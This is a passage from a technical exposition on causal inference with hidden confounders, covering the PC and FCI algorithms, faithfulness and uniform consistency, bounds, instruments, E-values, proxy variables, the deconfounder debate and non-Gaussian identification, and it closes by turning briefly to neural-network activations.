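The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses this rule. Suppose W₁ and W₂ each influence X, X influences Y, and there are no hidden common causes. The data then show that W₁ and W₂ are independent, and that both are independent of Y given X. From these facts PC reconstructs the graph as follows:

1. Join every pair of variables, which gives six edges.
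2. Remove the edge between any two variables that are independent given some set of the others. W₁ – W₂ goes because the two are independent with nothing held fixed. W₁ – Y and W₂ – Y go because X separates them. This leaves W₁ – X, W₂ – X and X – Y.
3. Find the colliders. If two unjoined variables have a common neighbour, it is a collider between them unless it belongs to the set that separated them. Nothing had to be held fixed to separate W₁ from W₂, so W₁ → X ← W₂. Separating W₁ from Y did require X, so X is not a collider between those two.
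4. Direct the remaining edges where possible. An arrow from Y to X would make X a collider between W₁ and Y, which step 3 ruled out. The edge must therefore be X → Y.

The result is the true graph, and no other graph over these four variables implies the same independences. The true graph has no back-door path from X to Y, so the effect of X on Y is just P(y | x).

Without W₂, PC would return W₁ – X – Y with no edge directions, because a chain in either direction and a fork at X all imply the same independence.

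### Faithfulness

PC also assumes faithfulness, which means that the only independences in the data are those the graph implies. Spirtes and Zhang (2014) explain in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* that the Markov condition alone guarantees that the edges PC keeps are real. PC needs faithfulness to justify removing an edge, because two variables can be independent even though one causes the other.

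*Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) gives an example of a linear model with standardised variables in which Z influences X with strength 0.9 and Y with strength −0.8, while X influences Y with strength 0.72. The correlation between X and Y is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, so PC would remove the edge between them, although X has a large effect on Y. A similar cancellation occurs when cold weather cools a house and the thermostat turns up the heating, so the indoor temperature may be unrelated to the weather outside.

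The standard defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation requires a coincidence. If the coefficients of a linear model came from any smooth distribution, exact cancellation would have probability zero. This argument is weaker for systems designed or evolved to keep a quantity constant.

Some violations of faithfulness are detectable. Suppose one set that separates W₁ from W₂ contains X and another does not. No faithful graph allows both, so a cautious version of PC described by Spirtes and Zhang marks the triple (W₁, X, W₂) as ambiguous instead of choosing a direction for its edges.

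### Dropping causal sufficiency

The FCI ("fast causal inference") algorithm assumes the Markov and faithfulness conditions for the full graph, including its hidden variables, but does not assume causal sufficiency. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes FCI's output as a partial ancestral graph, which represents all the causal graphs compatible with the independences in the data.

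An ancestral graph contains only measured variables, and joins two of them if no set of the others can separate them. Its arrows show which variables are causes of which, directly or through other variables. A circle at the end of an edge means that compatible graphs disagree about whether an arrowhead belongs there. If the sample was not itself selected on a consequence of the variables, the edges have these meanings:

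| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B. They may also share a hidden cause. |
| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other, and they share a hidden cause. |
| A ∘→ B | B does not cause A. Either A causes B, or they share a hidden cause, or both. |
| A ∘–∘ B | The data leave all of these possibilities open, in both directions. |

Given the same independences as before, FCI removes the same three edges and starts with a circle at both ends of each remaining one. It then tests some further sets of variables, because hidden causes can make it necessary to condition on variables that PC would not try, but in this example it finds nothing more to remove. As in PC, X is a collider between W₁ and W₂, so both of their edges get an arrowhead at X. Since X is not a collider between W₁ and Y, the edge between X and Y cannot have an arrowhead at X. X must therefore cause Y, and the result is

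W₁ ∘→ X ←∘ W₂, with X → Y.

The circles mark what the weaker assumptions leave undetermined. PC's output shows W₁ and W₂ as causes of X, but each may instead only share a hidden cause with X.

The arrow from X to Y remains. It is "visible" in the sense used earlier for adjustment, because W₁ has an edge with an arrowhead at X and no edge to Y. X and Y therefore share no hidden cause, and the effect is still P(y | x). Robins and colleagues point out that three variables are enough for the same conclusion when the time order is known.

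FCI can sometimes also identify which variables share a hidden cause. In an example from *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, X₂ and X₄ influence X₁, while X₁ and X₅ influence an outcome Y. X₂ also influences X₃, which shares a hidden cause with Y. If every link has strength one and every independent source of variation has variance one, regressing Y on the five measured variables gives X₃ a coefficient of 0.5 and X₂ a coefficient of −0.5, although neither influences Y directly. The book's search method correctly identifies X₁ as a cause of Y and a hidden cause as the only link between X₃ and Y.

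### Wrong arrows and undecided marks

PC can return a definite but wrong answer when its assumption of causal sufficiency fails. Suppose W influences X, and X and Y share a hidden cause but have no effect on each other. W and Y are independent, and each is associated with X, so PC marks X as a collider and returns W → X ← Y. This graph implies that changing Y would change X, which is false. FCI returns W ∘→ X ←∘ Y, where the circle at Y allows for either an effect of Y on X or a hidden common cause.

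This caution is of little use when every pair of measured variables shares a hidden cause. No set of measured variables can then separate any pair, so under faithfulness the data contain no marginal or conditional independence. FCI therefore removes no edges and finds no colliders. For four variables, it returns all six edges with a circle at each of the twelve ends.

PC would also keep every edge and find no directions. If an analyst assumes causal sufficiency and adds a time order from another source, every edge becomes an arrow, and the parents' formula gives an effect for every pair. Any or all of these numbers could be wrong. The previous section showed that no variable's effect on its descendants is identifiable in such a graph, so FCI's uninformative output is correct.

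### The dispute over finite samples

In practice, an algorithm doesn't know the independences and has to test for them in a finite sample. If the Markov and faithfulness assumptions hold, suitable versions of PC and FCI are pointwise consistent, meaning that for any one distribution, the probability of a wrong conclusion goes to zero as the sample grows. The sample size needed to make that probability small depends on the distribution, which the analyst doesn't know. Uniform consistency would require a single sample size that works for all distributions satisfying the assumptions.

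Robins and colleagues prove that no method of inferring causal effects from such data can be uniformly consistent under these assumptions alone, because faithfulness excludes exact cancellations but not near ones. In their example, raising the effect of X from 0.72 to 0.73 makes the distribution faithful, but the correlation between X and Y is only 0.01. A standard test at the 5% level would need about 38,000 observations to have an even chance of detecting it. With an effect of 0.721, it would need 3.8 million. For any sample size, some effect just above 0.72 produces a correlation that the test will probably miss.

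The four-variable graph has the same problem even when there are no hidden causes. Consider two linear models with normally distributed disturbances, in which every variable has variance one and W₁ and W₂ are independent:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5W₁ + 0.5W₂ + noise | 0.39W₁ + 0.39W₂ + 0.37Y + noise |
| Y | 0.6X + noise | 0.3W₁ + 0.3W₂ + noise |

Both models produce the same data, up to rounding. The effect of X on Y is 0.6 in the first model and zero in the second, where Y causes X. Faithfulness excludes the second model because W₁ directly influences Y in it, yet the two are independent given X. But changing both coefficients of 0.3 to 0.301, with small compensating changes in the equation for X, makes the second model faithful. PC's test of whether W₁ and Y are independent given X would then need about 1.8 million observations to have an even chance of detecting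 the dependence.

Robins and colleagues prove that if hidden causes are possible, there is no uniformly consistent test of one variable's effect on another in linear models with normal disturbances, whatever other variables are measured. Spirtes and Scheines, who helped develop the search methods, co-wrote the paper, so the disagreement is about what the theorem implies for practice.

Robins and Wasserman argue in *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association without Background Knowledge* that the favourable large-sample results implicitly assume that the probability of "no unmeasured common causes" is not small relative to the sample size. They think this probability should be small in observational studies because there are so many possible common causes.

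What an analyst should conclude from a near-zero correlation depends on how likely they considered each explanation beforehand. Suppose 10,000 observations give a correlation between X and Y within 0.01 of zero. If X and Y have no connection, the probability of a correlation this small is about 68%. The other explanation is that X's effect on Y nearly cancels the association produced by a hidden common cause. If the combined correlation is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, the probability is about 2%. An analyst who initially considered the two explanations equally likely should now favour no connection by about 34 to 1, but one who initially gave it a chance of only 1 in 1,000 should still favour cancellation by about 29 to 1.

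Wasserman goes further in his lecture notes and calls causal discovery impossible, arguing that causal effects depend on unobserved variables and so cannot be estimated. This argument is too broad, because the front-door formula can compute an effect despite a hidden cause, without data on that cause. But the formula requires a graph, so the narrower objection to learning the graph from data still stands.

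In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, first presented in 2003, Zhang and Spirtes (2012) reply by strengthening faithfulness. For linear models with normal disturbances, they assume that every correlation or partial correlation the graph does not force to zero is larger in absolute value than a fixed λ. With λ = 0.05, for instance, the effect in the cancellation example could not lie between 0.67 and 0.77. Under this assumption, the usual algorithms, including FCI with hidden causes, become uniformly consistent.

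Strong faithfulness is hard to believe because it excludes weak arrows as well as near-cancellations, and it becomes harder to satisfy as variables are added. For example, three independent causes of one variable cannot all have a correlation above 0.58 with it. Spirtes and Zhang cite work by Caroline Uhler and colleagues indicating that the assumption is likely to fail when there are many variables, unless λ is very small.

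Zhang and Spirtes also propose a milder condition, that a small partial correlation implies a small direct effect. This allows weak arrows, but in general it restores uniform consistency only under causal sufficiency. Spirtes and Zhang later weakened the condition further, so that a similar requirement applies only to triangles, which are sets of three variables all joined to one another. Their method aims to estimate the strengths of arrows and may miss weak ones. It also assumes causal sufficiency, and they say it is unclear whether their weaker assumptions are substantially more likely to hold.

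Uniform consistency is a demanding standard. Adjustment for a measured, continuous common cause also fails it without smoothness assumptions, as an earlier section explained, and few people consider adjustment worthless. But smoothness is often plausible, whereas Robins and Wasserman give a specific reason to doubt that hidden causes are absent. Their objection is therefore strongest in the settings for which FCI was designed. The replies that relax strong faithfulness do not answer it, because they again assume causal sufficiency.

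### How accurate FCI is in simulations

Simulations show how well the algorithm performs on typical rather than worst-case distributions. *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* (2025) compares FCI with a version that starts from partial knowledge of the graph. This knowledge groups the variables into clusters and specifies how the clusters are connected. In one simulation, hidden variables occurred only within clusters, with these results:

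| | FCI | FCI with cluster knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Reported edges that were correct | 92.1% | 89.9% |
| True edges found | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| Reported arrows that were correct | 70.5% | 81.3% |
| True arrows found | 46.4% | 50.1% |

FCI was much better at finding which variables were connected than at finding the direction of each connection. Nearly three in ten of its arrows were wrong, and a causal effect depends on those arrows. Background knowledge reduced the errors, but the algorithm still missed half the true arrows.

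Newer methods reduce some of these problems. *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (2025) combines a search for well-fitting graphs with targeted independence tests, and reports better accuracy and scalability than existing FCI-type methods. *LNML-based Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* (2026) tests another method on graphs with five measured variables and one hidden one. It recovered directed arrows better than FCI, but even in graphs this small, identifying which pairs of variables shared the hidden cause "remains difficult".

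### Adjusting without the full graph

An analyst interested in a single effect can avoid some of these errors by testing only the independences that matter for it. Entner, Hoyer and Spirtes proposed such a test for back-door adjustment in 2013. It assumes that the candidate adjustment variables precede the treatment and the treatment precedes the outcome. The analyst looks for a variable W and a set Z such that W and the outcome are dependent given Z, but independent given Z and the treatment. Under faithfulness, Z is then a valid adjustment set. In the four-variable example, W₁ passes this test with Z empty, so no adjustment is needed.

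Shah, Shanmugam and Kocaoglu (2023), in *Front-door Adjustment Beyond Markov Equivalence with Limited Graph Knowledge*, develop a counterpart for the front-door formula. They assume that the treatment T affects the outcome Y, that the two share a hidden cause, and that the analyst has measured and can name every variable T directly affects. Call this set of variables B. The analyst searches the remaining variables for a set Z that meets three conditions:

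- B and Y are independent given T and Z.
- Part of Z is independent of T.
- The rest of Z is independent of T given B and the first part.

If such a set exists, the front-door formula with Z as the mediator gives the correct effect.

In the smoking example, suppose that tar affects cancer only through cell damage, and that researchers can measure both tar (B) and cell damage (Z). If a hazardous workplace influenced both tar and cancer, the two would remain dependent given smoking and cell damage, and the first condition would fail. Measuring the second mediator therefore lets researchers test Imbens's objection, as well as whether the gene influences tar. They cannot test whether smoking causes cancer by some other route, because the method assumes that the analyst already knows everything smoking directly affects.

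The first condition alone guarantees that the effect is identifiable, but does not determine which formula to use. In a simulated graph that met only this condition, the front-door formula estimated the effect with an average error of 0.38, even with 50,000 observations per run.

Shah and colleagues counted how often a suitable set exists in random graphs. Every graph had a hidden common cause of treatment and outcome, and they varied the chance that any other pair of variables shared one. With ten measured variables and about two direct causes for most of them, the method succeeded in 43 of 100 graphs when there were no other hidden causes. It succeeded in 23 when each other pair had a 5% chance of sharing one, and in 6 when the chance was 10%. With fifteen variables and about four direct causes for most, it succeeded in at most 4 of 100 graphs, and in none when other hidden causes were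 possible.

A complete algorithm that starts from the true partial ancestral graph succeeded in none of these cases. It did not use the extra information about which variables the treatment directly affects, so the comparison shows how much that information helps.

Assumptions about which variables the treatment directly affects can be wrong. Shah and colleagues, for example, used German credit records to estimate the effect of being over 25 on credit risk, with two versions of the formula that should agree if the assumptions hold. When they assumed that age directly affects savings, job and number of dependants, the estimates were 0.0125 and 0.0105. When they left out job, they got 0.0084 and −0.0046. They took this disagreement as a sign that age does directly affect job. On a second dataset, of adults' incomes, they found no set of variables that passed the tests.

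## What extra assumptions can recover

An analyst whose graph contains a hedge can either report every effect that fits the data or add an assumption that is not in the graph. The earlier bow example can serve as a test case. In it, X equals 1 in half of cases, and Y equals 1 in 75% of the cases with X = 1 and 25% of those with X = 0. A hidden cause may influence both X and Y.

### Bounds from the data alone

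Setting X to 1 for everyone changes nothing for the half of the population that already had X = 1, so 75% of them still have Y = 1. Nobody has seen what the other half would do, and their share could be anything from 0 to 1. Therefore

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 ≤ P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) ≤ 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1,

which is 0.375 to 0.875. By the same reasoning, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) lies between 0.125 and 0.625. The smallest possible effect is 0.375 − 0.625 = −0.25, and the largest is 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75.

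Li and Pearl (2021), in *Bounds on Causal Effects and Application to High Dimensional Data*, credit the general rule to Tian and Pearl:

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ 1 − P(x, y′),

where y′ means that y does not occur. The rule holds for every causal graph. When treatment and outcome each have two values, the resulting interval for the effect is always exactly 1 wide and always contains zero. It rules out half of the range from −1 to 1 but can never show whether the treatment helps or harms.

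Knowing something about the hidden cause can narrow the interval. Li and Pearl consider an adjustment set of which the data contain only one part, W. The other part, U, is hidden, but the analyst knows its overall distribution from another source, such as a census. With U measured, the back-door formula would be

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w,u P(x, y, w, u) P(w, u) / P(x, w, u).

All three probabilities on the right are unknown. But their sums over u must equal P(x, y, w), P(w) and P(x, w), which we can estimate from the data, and none of them can exceed P(u). A computer searches for the smallest and largest values the right-hand side can take within these limits.

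In a simulated example, 192 of 700 patients chose to take a drug, and 158 of them recovered. Blood type and age both influenced the choice and the recovery. Nobody recorded the patients' ages, but 85.43% of people in the region were under 70. Without extra assumptions, the bounds on the recovery rate if everyone took the drug are 23% and 95%. Using blood type and the age distribution raises the lower bound to 47% and leaves the upper bound unchanged. The true rate was 75%.

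Li and Pearl recommend the midpoint of the interval as an estimate, here 71%. This was close to the true value, but the data give no reason to prefer the midpoint to any other value in the interval. Across 1,000 randomly generated distributions, their method modestly reduced the average width, from 0.49 to 0.38. It may be possible to narrow the bounds further, because the search does not require the over-70s in the two blood groups to add up to their known share of the population.

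### Instruments

An instrument, such as random assignment in a trial where some patients ignore it, influences the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. Suppose that half the patients are assigned to a treatment, with these results:

| | Took it, recovered | Took it, did not recover | Did not take it, recovered | Did not take it, did not recover |
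|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 65.5% | 24.5% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Not assigned | 9.5% | 0.5% | 24.5% | 65.5% |

If we ignore assignment, these data are the same as in the bow example. But randomisation makes each group a fair sample of the population, so the bounds must hold within each group. In the assigned group 10% went untreated, so the recovery rate if everyone took the treatment lies between 65.5% and 75.5%. Data from the other group bound the rate if nobody took it between 24.5% and 34.5%. The effect is therefore between 0.31 and 0.51, whereas the bounds without assignment were −0.25 and 0.75.

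Alexander Balke and Pearl showed in 1997 how to compute the tightest possible bounds. They sort people into 16 types, combining four responses to assignment (always taking the treatment, never taking it, obeying, or doing the opposite) with four ways the outcome can respond to treatment. The shares of the types are unknown but must reproduce the table. Balke and Pearl use linear programming to find the smallest and largest effects that such shares allow. For this table the bounds are again 0.31 to 0.51, though for other data they can be narrower than the simple ones.

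A linear model turns the interval into a single number. Let Z be the instrument and suppose

X = aZ + dU + e₁  
Y = bX + cU + e₂

with Z independent of U and of both disturbances. One extra unit of Z adds a to X and so ab to Y. Dividing the effect of Z on Y by its effect on X gives b, and the hidden cause drops out. In the trial, assignment raises recovery from 34% to 66% and treatment from 10% to 90%, so the ratio is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4.

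This works because the equation for Y gives everyone the same effect b. Without that assumption, the ratio reflects only people whose treatment depends on their assignment. Imbens and Joshua Angrist proved in 1994 that it equals the average effect among people who would follow either assignment, provided that nobody would do the opposite of both. In the trial, those who would follow either assignment would then make up 80% of patients. The other 20% would always or never take the treatment, so we can't observe how they would fare otherwise, and the average effect over all patients could still be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.51.

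The method fails if the instrument affects the outcome other than through the treatment, for example because patients who know their assignment change their diet. A weak instrument magnifies the error. If assignment changed the treatment of only 5% of patients, a direct effect of 1 percentage point on recovery would shift the ratio by 20 points. Researchers can sometimes detect a bad instrument from the data, because the lower bound from one group may exceed the upper bound from the other.

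### Sensitivity analysis

Researchers without an instrument can calculate how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to produce the whole association. In the classic case, the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested in the 1950s that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues responded in 1959 with an argument that needs no data on genes.

Suppose that smoking has no effect, and that the risk of cancer is r₁ for carriers of the gene and a lower r₀ for everyone else. If a fraction p₁ of smokers and p₀ of non-smokers carry it, the ratio of the smokers' risk to the non-smokers' is

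[r₀ + (r₁ − r₀)p₁] / [r₀ + (r₁ − r₀)p₀] ≤ p₁ / p₀.

The inequality holds because adding r₀ to both the numerator and denominator moves the ratio closer to one. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so to explain this difference, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 12% of non-smokers carried it, more than 100% of smokers would have to, which is impossible.

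Cornfield's condition concerns only the link between the hidden cause and smoking. Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele derived a stricter one that also uses the link with the outcome. If the hidden cause is a times as common among the treated and multiplies the risk by b, it can produce a risk ratio of at most ab / (a + b − 1). Setting a equal to b gives the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017. For an observed risk ratio R above one, it is

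E = R + √(R(R − 1)).

For smoking, E = 9 + √72, or about 17.5. A gene 17.5 times as common among smokers would have to multiply the risk of cancer by 17.5 to explain the association. A gene only 12 times as common would have to multiply the risk by 33. By contrast, a risk ratio of 1.5 has an E-value of about 2.4, which an ordinary confounder could easily reach.

With the E-value, researchers can replace the claim that nothing was left out with a claim about how strong an omitted cause could be. That claim is easier to defend for smoking than for most associations because few known causes of cancer are strong enough to explain away the association. The E-value does not show whether such a cause exists or estimate the effect of smoking.

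### Two proxies for one hidden cause

A proxy, a measured variable that carries information about the hidden cause, can do more. In the drug example, severity influences both treatment and recovery. Suppose nobody recorded severity, but the data include a nurse's impression of it, which is right for 90% of patients, and a blood test, which is right for 80%. Their errors are independent of each other and of everything else. Half of all patients test positive for severe disease.

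| | Recovered | Tested positive |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, nurse noted "severe" | 41.4% | 78.4% |
| Treated, nurse noted "mild" | 74.6% | 38.5% |
| Untreated, nurse noted "severe" | 45.4% | 61.5% |
| Untreated, nurse noted "mild" | 78.6% | 21.6% |

The true effect is a gain of 10 percentage points. Adjusting for the nurse's impression gives a loss of 4 points, because severity still varies among patients with the same note. Adjusting for both proxies gives a loss of about half a point.

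The two proxies can still give the right answer. Among treated patients, a mixture of 28.9% with "severe" notes and 71.1% with "mild" notes has the same rate of positive tests as the population, 50%. The test depends only on severity, so this mixture must also have the population's share of severe cases. Its recovery rate is 0.289 × 41.4% + 0.711 × 74.6% = 65%, which is the rate if everyone took the drug. For untreated patients, the weights are 71.1% and 28.9%, and the recovery rate is 55%, which is the rate if no one took it.

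Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, prove the general result. U must account for all the confounding, and the proxies Z and W must satisfy two conditions:

- Given U, W is independent of both Z and the treatment.
- Given U and the treatment, Z is independent of the outcome.

Z may therefore influence the treatment, and W may influence the outcome. If U, Z and W each have k values, the effect is

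P(y | do(x)) = P(y | Z, x) P(W | Z, x)⁻¹ P(W).

Here P(y | Z, x) is a row with one entry for each value of Z. P(W | Z, x) is a matrix with a row for each value of W and a column for each value of Z, and P(W) is a column. The product of the last two factors gives the mixing weights. In larger examples some weights may be negative, but the formula still works.

The proof follows the same steps as the example. The conditions on the proxies imply

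P(W | Z, x) = P(W | U) P(U | Z, x)  
P(y | Z, x) = P(y | U, x) P(U | Z, x).

Let q be the column of weights for which P(W | Z, x) q = P(W). Since P(W) = P(W | U) P(U) and P(W | U) is invertible, P(U | Z, x) q = P(U). Multiplying the second equation on the right by q then gives P(y | U, x) P(U), which is the back-door formula, so we can compute the effect without knowing how accurate either proxy is.

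The matrix P(W | Z, x) must be invertible for every treatment value. With two-valued proxies, this means that W and Z must be associated within each treatment group. Miao and colleagues point out that analysts can check this with data, but the check is valid only if they know how many values U has. If severity had three levels, two-valued proxies could pass the check and the formula could still be wrong, because different mixtures of the three levels can produce the same rate of positive tests. When one proxy has too few values, analysts may still be able to test whether the treatment has any effect.

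Weak proxies also make the estimate unstable. If the blood test were right only 55% of the time, the gap in positive tests between the nurse's two groups would be a sixth as large, and the same error in measuring it would distort the weights six times as much.

For continuous variables, a completeness condition replaces invertibility. It requires that, at each treatment value, no function of U other than zero has an average of zero at every value of Z. In other words, Z must respond to every kind of variation in U. Miao and colleagues also impose a similar condition linking Z and W. The analyst then looks for a function h that satisfies

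P(y | z, x) = ∫ h(w, x, y) f(w | z, x) dw

for every z, where f is a probability density. The effect is h averaged over the population's distribution of W. Solving such an equation from a finite sample is very difficult without further assumptions about the form of h.

The linear case is much easier. Regressing the outcome on Z and X gives coefficients α₁ and α₂, and regressing W on Z and X gives β₁ and β₂. The effect of X is α₂ − α₁β₂/β₁. The subtracted term is the part of α₂ that comes from the hidden cause.

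Proxies can also stand in for an unmeasured treatment or outcome, such as socio-economic status, for which researchers may have only income, wealth and education. Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *The Evaluation of Causal Effects in Studies with an Unobserved Exposure/Outcome Variable*, give conditions under which two groups of proxies identify the effect. The two groups must be independent of each other given the unmeasured variable and some measured ones. The analyst must also know how the probabilities of the hidden categories rank, because the categories cannot be told apart from the data alone. Without that ranking, Kuroki and Cai obtain only bounds on the effect.

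### A front-door mediator with its own hidden cause

The front-door formula fails if a hidden cause influences the mediator as well as the treatment or outcome, the objection critics raised about tar. Guo, Wen and Shpitser (2026), in *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding*, show how proxies can help. Their graph has one hidden cause, U, that influences treatment, mediator and outcome, and others that influence only treatment and outcome. If U were measured, a modified front-door formula would give the effect:

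P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m,x′,u P(y | x′, m, u) P(m | x, u) P(x′, u).

The analyst needs two proxies for U and none for the other hidden causes. Guo and colleagues give three sets of assumptions that suffice:

- In the first set, Z may be associated with the treatment and W with the outcome, even given U. Two functions like h, solved one after the other, replace the terms that involve U. Bai and colleagues had already published this result in 2025.
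- The second set instead lets W be associated with both treatment and outcome but requires Z to be independent of the treatment given U. Neither of these first two sets is more general than the other.
- The third requires W, Z and the outcome to be independent of one another given U, the treatment and the mediator, and W to be independent of treatment and mediator given U. It identifies the whole joint distribution, including U, except for the labels of U's values.

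All three sets include completeness conditions, which Guo and colleagues say no data can test. The mediator must also still carry the whole effect.

In the peanut study, household exposure might influence what a child eats, the child's antibodies and the risk of allergy. Peanut protein in household dust and the parents' shopping records could serve as proxies for that exposure. The first set of assumptions allows shopping to depend on what the child eats, but requires that the dust not depend on it once household exposure is fixed. The requirement about dust is doubtful in a home where a small child eats peanuts every week.

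### Inferring the hidden cause from many treatments

Proxies have to be found and measured, but Wang and Blei (2018), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, proposed that a study of many treatments might already contain the information needed to adjust for an unobserved confounder. Their example is the effect of each actor on a film's revenue. Genre influences both casting and revenue. Even if nobody recorded the genre, the cast lists contain information about it, because actors who make the same kind of film tend to appear together.

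Their method, the deconfounder, has three steps:

1. Fit a model in which the treatments (here, the presence of each actor) are independent given a hidden variable.
2. Use the model to infer that variable for each film.
3. Adjust for the inferred variable as if it were a measured confounder.

Researchers can check how well the model fits the casts, but not the other main assumption, that no hidden variable influences just one treatment and the outcome. This assumption would fail if a star accepted only films with large budgets, since the budget would affect revenue without leaving a pattern among the other actors.

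D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, proved that these ingredients are not enough. In a linear counterexample, the same data are consistent with effects of the opposite sign and effects nearly twice the true size, and adding more treatments does not shrink this range. The counterexample works because the scale of the hidden variable is arbitrary. But D'Amour also proved that even if the data determine the joint distribution of the treatments and the hidden variable, the effect of setting all the treatments cannot be identified without restrictions on how the outcome depends on these variables. The only exception is when there is no confounding.

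Suppose 30% of all films are action films, but among films with a particular cast, half are action films and half succeed. Casting patterns may reveal the share of action films, but not which films succeeded. If only the action films with this cast succeeded, giving the cast to every film would produce a success rate of 30%, but if only the others did, the rate would be 70%.

It might seem that more actors would solve the problem by making the genre certain. But suppose the cast then reveals the genre exactly, and this cast appears only in films of other genres, half of which succeed. The back-door formula gives

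0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × P(success | this cast, action film).

The last probability cannot be estimated from the data, because action films with this cast never occur, so the success rate could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65. D'Amour proves that positivity fails whenever the treatments determine a hidden variable that takes more than one value. Positivity requires each combination of treatments to occur with every value of the hidden variable, but if the treatments determine that variable, each combination occurs with only one.

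When the data don't identify an effect, arbitrary modelling choices can determine the estimate. D'Amour fitted a model to 15,000 simulated cases and found that a weak penalty term, normally harmless, could move the estimate to almost any value in the range of possible effects. After D'Amour added two proxies for the hidden variable, the penalty made little difference.

Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, dispute the central step of the argument. Suppose two treatments are independent fair coin flips, and a potential outcome equals 1 exactly when the flips differ. Each treatment alone is independent of that potential outcome, but the two together determine it. The treatments are still independent of each other given a third, irrelevant coin flip, so the third flip qualifies as an inferred hidden variable,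 but adjusting for it removes none of the confounding.

Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, reply that the irrelevant coin violates their assumptions, because the inferred variable must be a fixed function of the treatments. They also assume that some variable both makes the treatments independent and, with the measured covariates, removes all confounding. Together these assumptions leave only one candidate for that variable, so the inferred variable must be the one that removes the confounding. They acknowledge that the inferred variable violates positivity for the full set of treatments, and say that their identification theorems therefore rest on further technical assumptions.

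In an update, Ogburn and colleagues accept that the revised assumptions remove confounding but argue that they undermine the theorems. If the hidden variable is a function of the treatments, the average outcome for a cast and a genre that never go together is undefined. Assuming a particular form for the outcome model cannot define this average, just as it could not define an average over cases in which A = 1 and A² = 10. This objection seems decisive when the goal is to estimate the effect of setting every treatment at once. Imai and Jiang (2019), in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, view the method more favourably but also conclude that it needs additional restrictions, which may severely limit its use.

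The effect of a single treatment is a more promising target. A film's genre may be obvious from the rest of the cast whether or not one particular actor appears, so positivity can hold for that actor. Adams and Hansen (2024) build on this idea in *Substitute Adjustment via Recovery of Latent Variables*. They assume an infinite list of variables that are independent given a hidden variable, and that the list determines the hidden variable exactly even with any one item left out. They prove that, when estimating the effect of one variable on the list, adjusting for the hidden variable then gives the same result as adjusting for all the others.

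Any real list of measured variables is finite, so the method assigns some cases the wrong hidden value. For a hidden variable with finitely many values, Adams and Hansen show that the resulting error in the estimate is at most proportional to the square root of the share of cases mislabelled. In their simulations with ten hidden groups, this share approached about 7% with 125 measured variables and 2% with 175. In large samples with strong confounding, their method was more accurate than ordinary penalised regression on the measured variables.

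These theorems concern an adjusted average, which equals the causal effect only if the other treatments form a valid adjustment set. This condition still excludes the case of the star who prefers large budgets. Treatments that influence one another cause a separate problem, for example when one actor recruits another. Wang and Blei (2019), in a reply also titled *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, advise against using the deconfounder in such cases.

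Adams and Hansen also discuss a 2023 study by Grimmer and colleagues, who concluded that in practice the deconfounder cannot replace a carefully designed study. Adams and Hansen agree that the method amounts to an assumption about the form of the regression. They see two practical advantages. Researchers can learn the hidden variable from a large dataset that doesn't include outcomes, and the computation stays manageable with millions of variables. Geneticists have long used a similar method to adjust for ancestry.

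### Linear models without normal distributions

The shape of a distribution can also carry causal information. Suppose Y = X + e, where X and e are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Regressing Y on X leaves the residual e, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y gives a slope of one half and leaves the residual X − Y/2. This residual is 0 when Y is −2 or 2, but −1 or 1 when Y is 0, so it depends on Y. Only the correct direction leaves an independent residual. If X and e were normally distributed, the residual would be independent in both directions, and the data could not distinguish them.

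*Causal Inference and Causal Discovery with Latent Variables* (Adams, 2024) explains the general result, which Shimizu and colleagues published in 2006. In a linear model without cycles or hidden common causes, the data determine every arrow and its strength if at most one of the independent disturbances is normally distributed. Covariances alone are not enough, because there are usually many ways to split a covariance matrix into contributions from independent sources. Statistics that involve three or more variables at a time generally allow only one such split, but they add no information to the covariances when the distributions are normal.

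A hidden common cause weakens the result. Consider the bow in linear form:

X = U + e₁  
Y = bX + cU + e₂

If U, e₁ and e₂ are independent and none is normally distributed, an analyst can learn from the data how each source influences X and Y, but not which source is U and which is e₁. A unit of either one adds 1 to X, but a unit of e₁ adds b to Y while a unit of U adds b + c. Exchanging their roles gives another model that fits equally well, in which the effect of X on Y is b + c instead of b. If these two values are 0 and 0.5, the analyst knows that X either has no effect on Y or has an effect of 0.5, and more data will not settle which.

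Some larger graphs avoid this ambiguity. Adams gives two local graphical conditions that are necessary and sufficient for identifying the whole graph, including the hidden variables. The bow cannot meet them, since two models fit. The approach also depends on linear equations and clearly non-normal disturbances. A disturbance that sums many small independent influences tends towards a normal distribution, and the closer it gets, the more data the analyst needs to tell the models apart.

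## Applying the criteria to neural-network activations

All the methods above compensate for unmeasured variables. In an artificial neural network, researchers can record every number the network computes, run it again on the same input, and change any number along the way. But hidden common causes are still a problem when researchers try to infer causal effects from recordings alone. They also arise in a different form when researchers study concepts instead of individual units.

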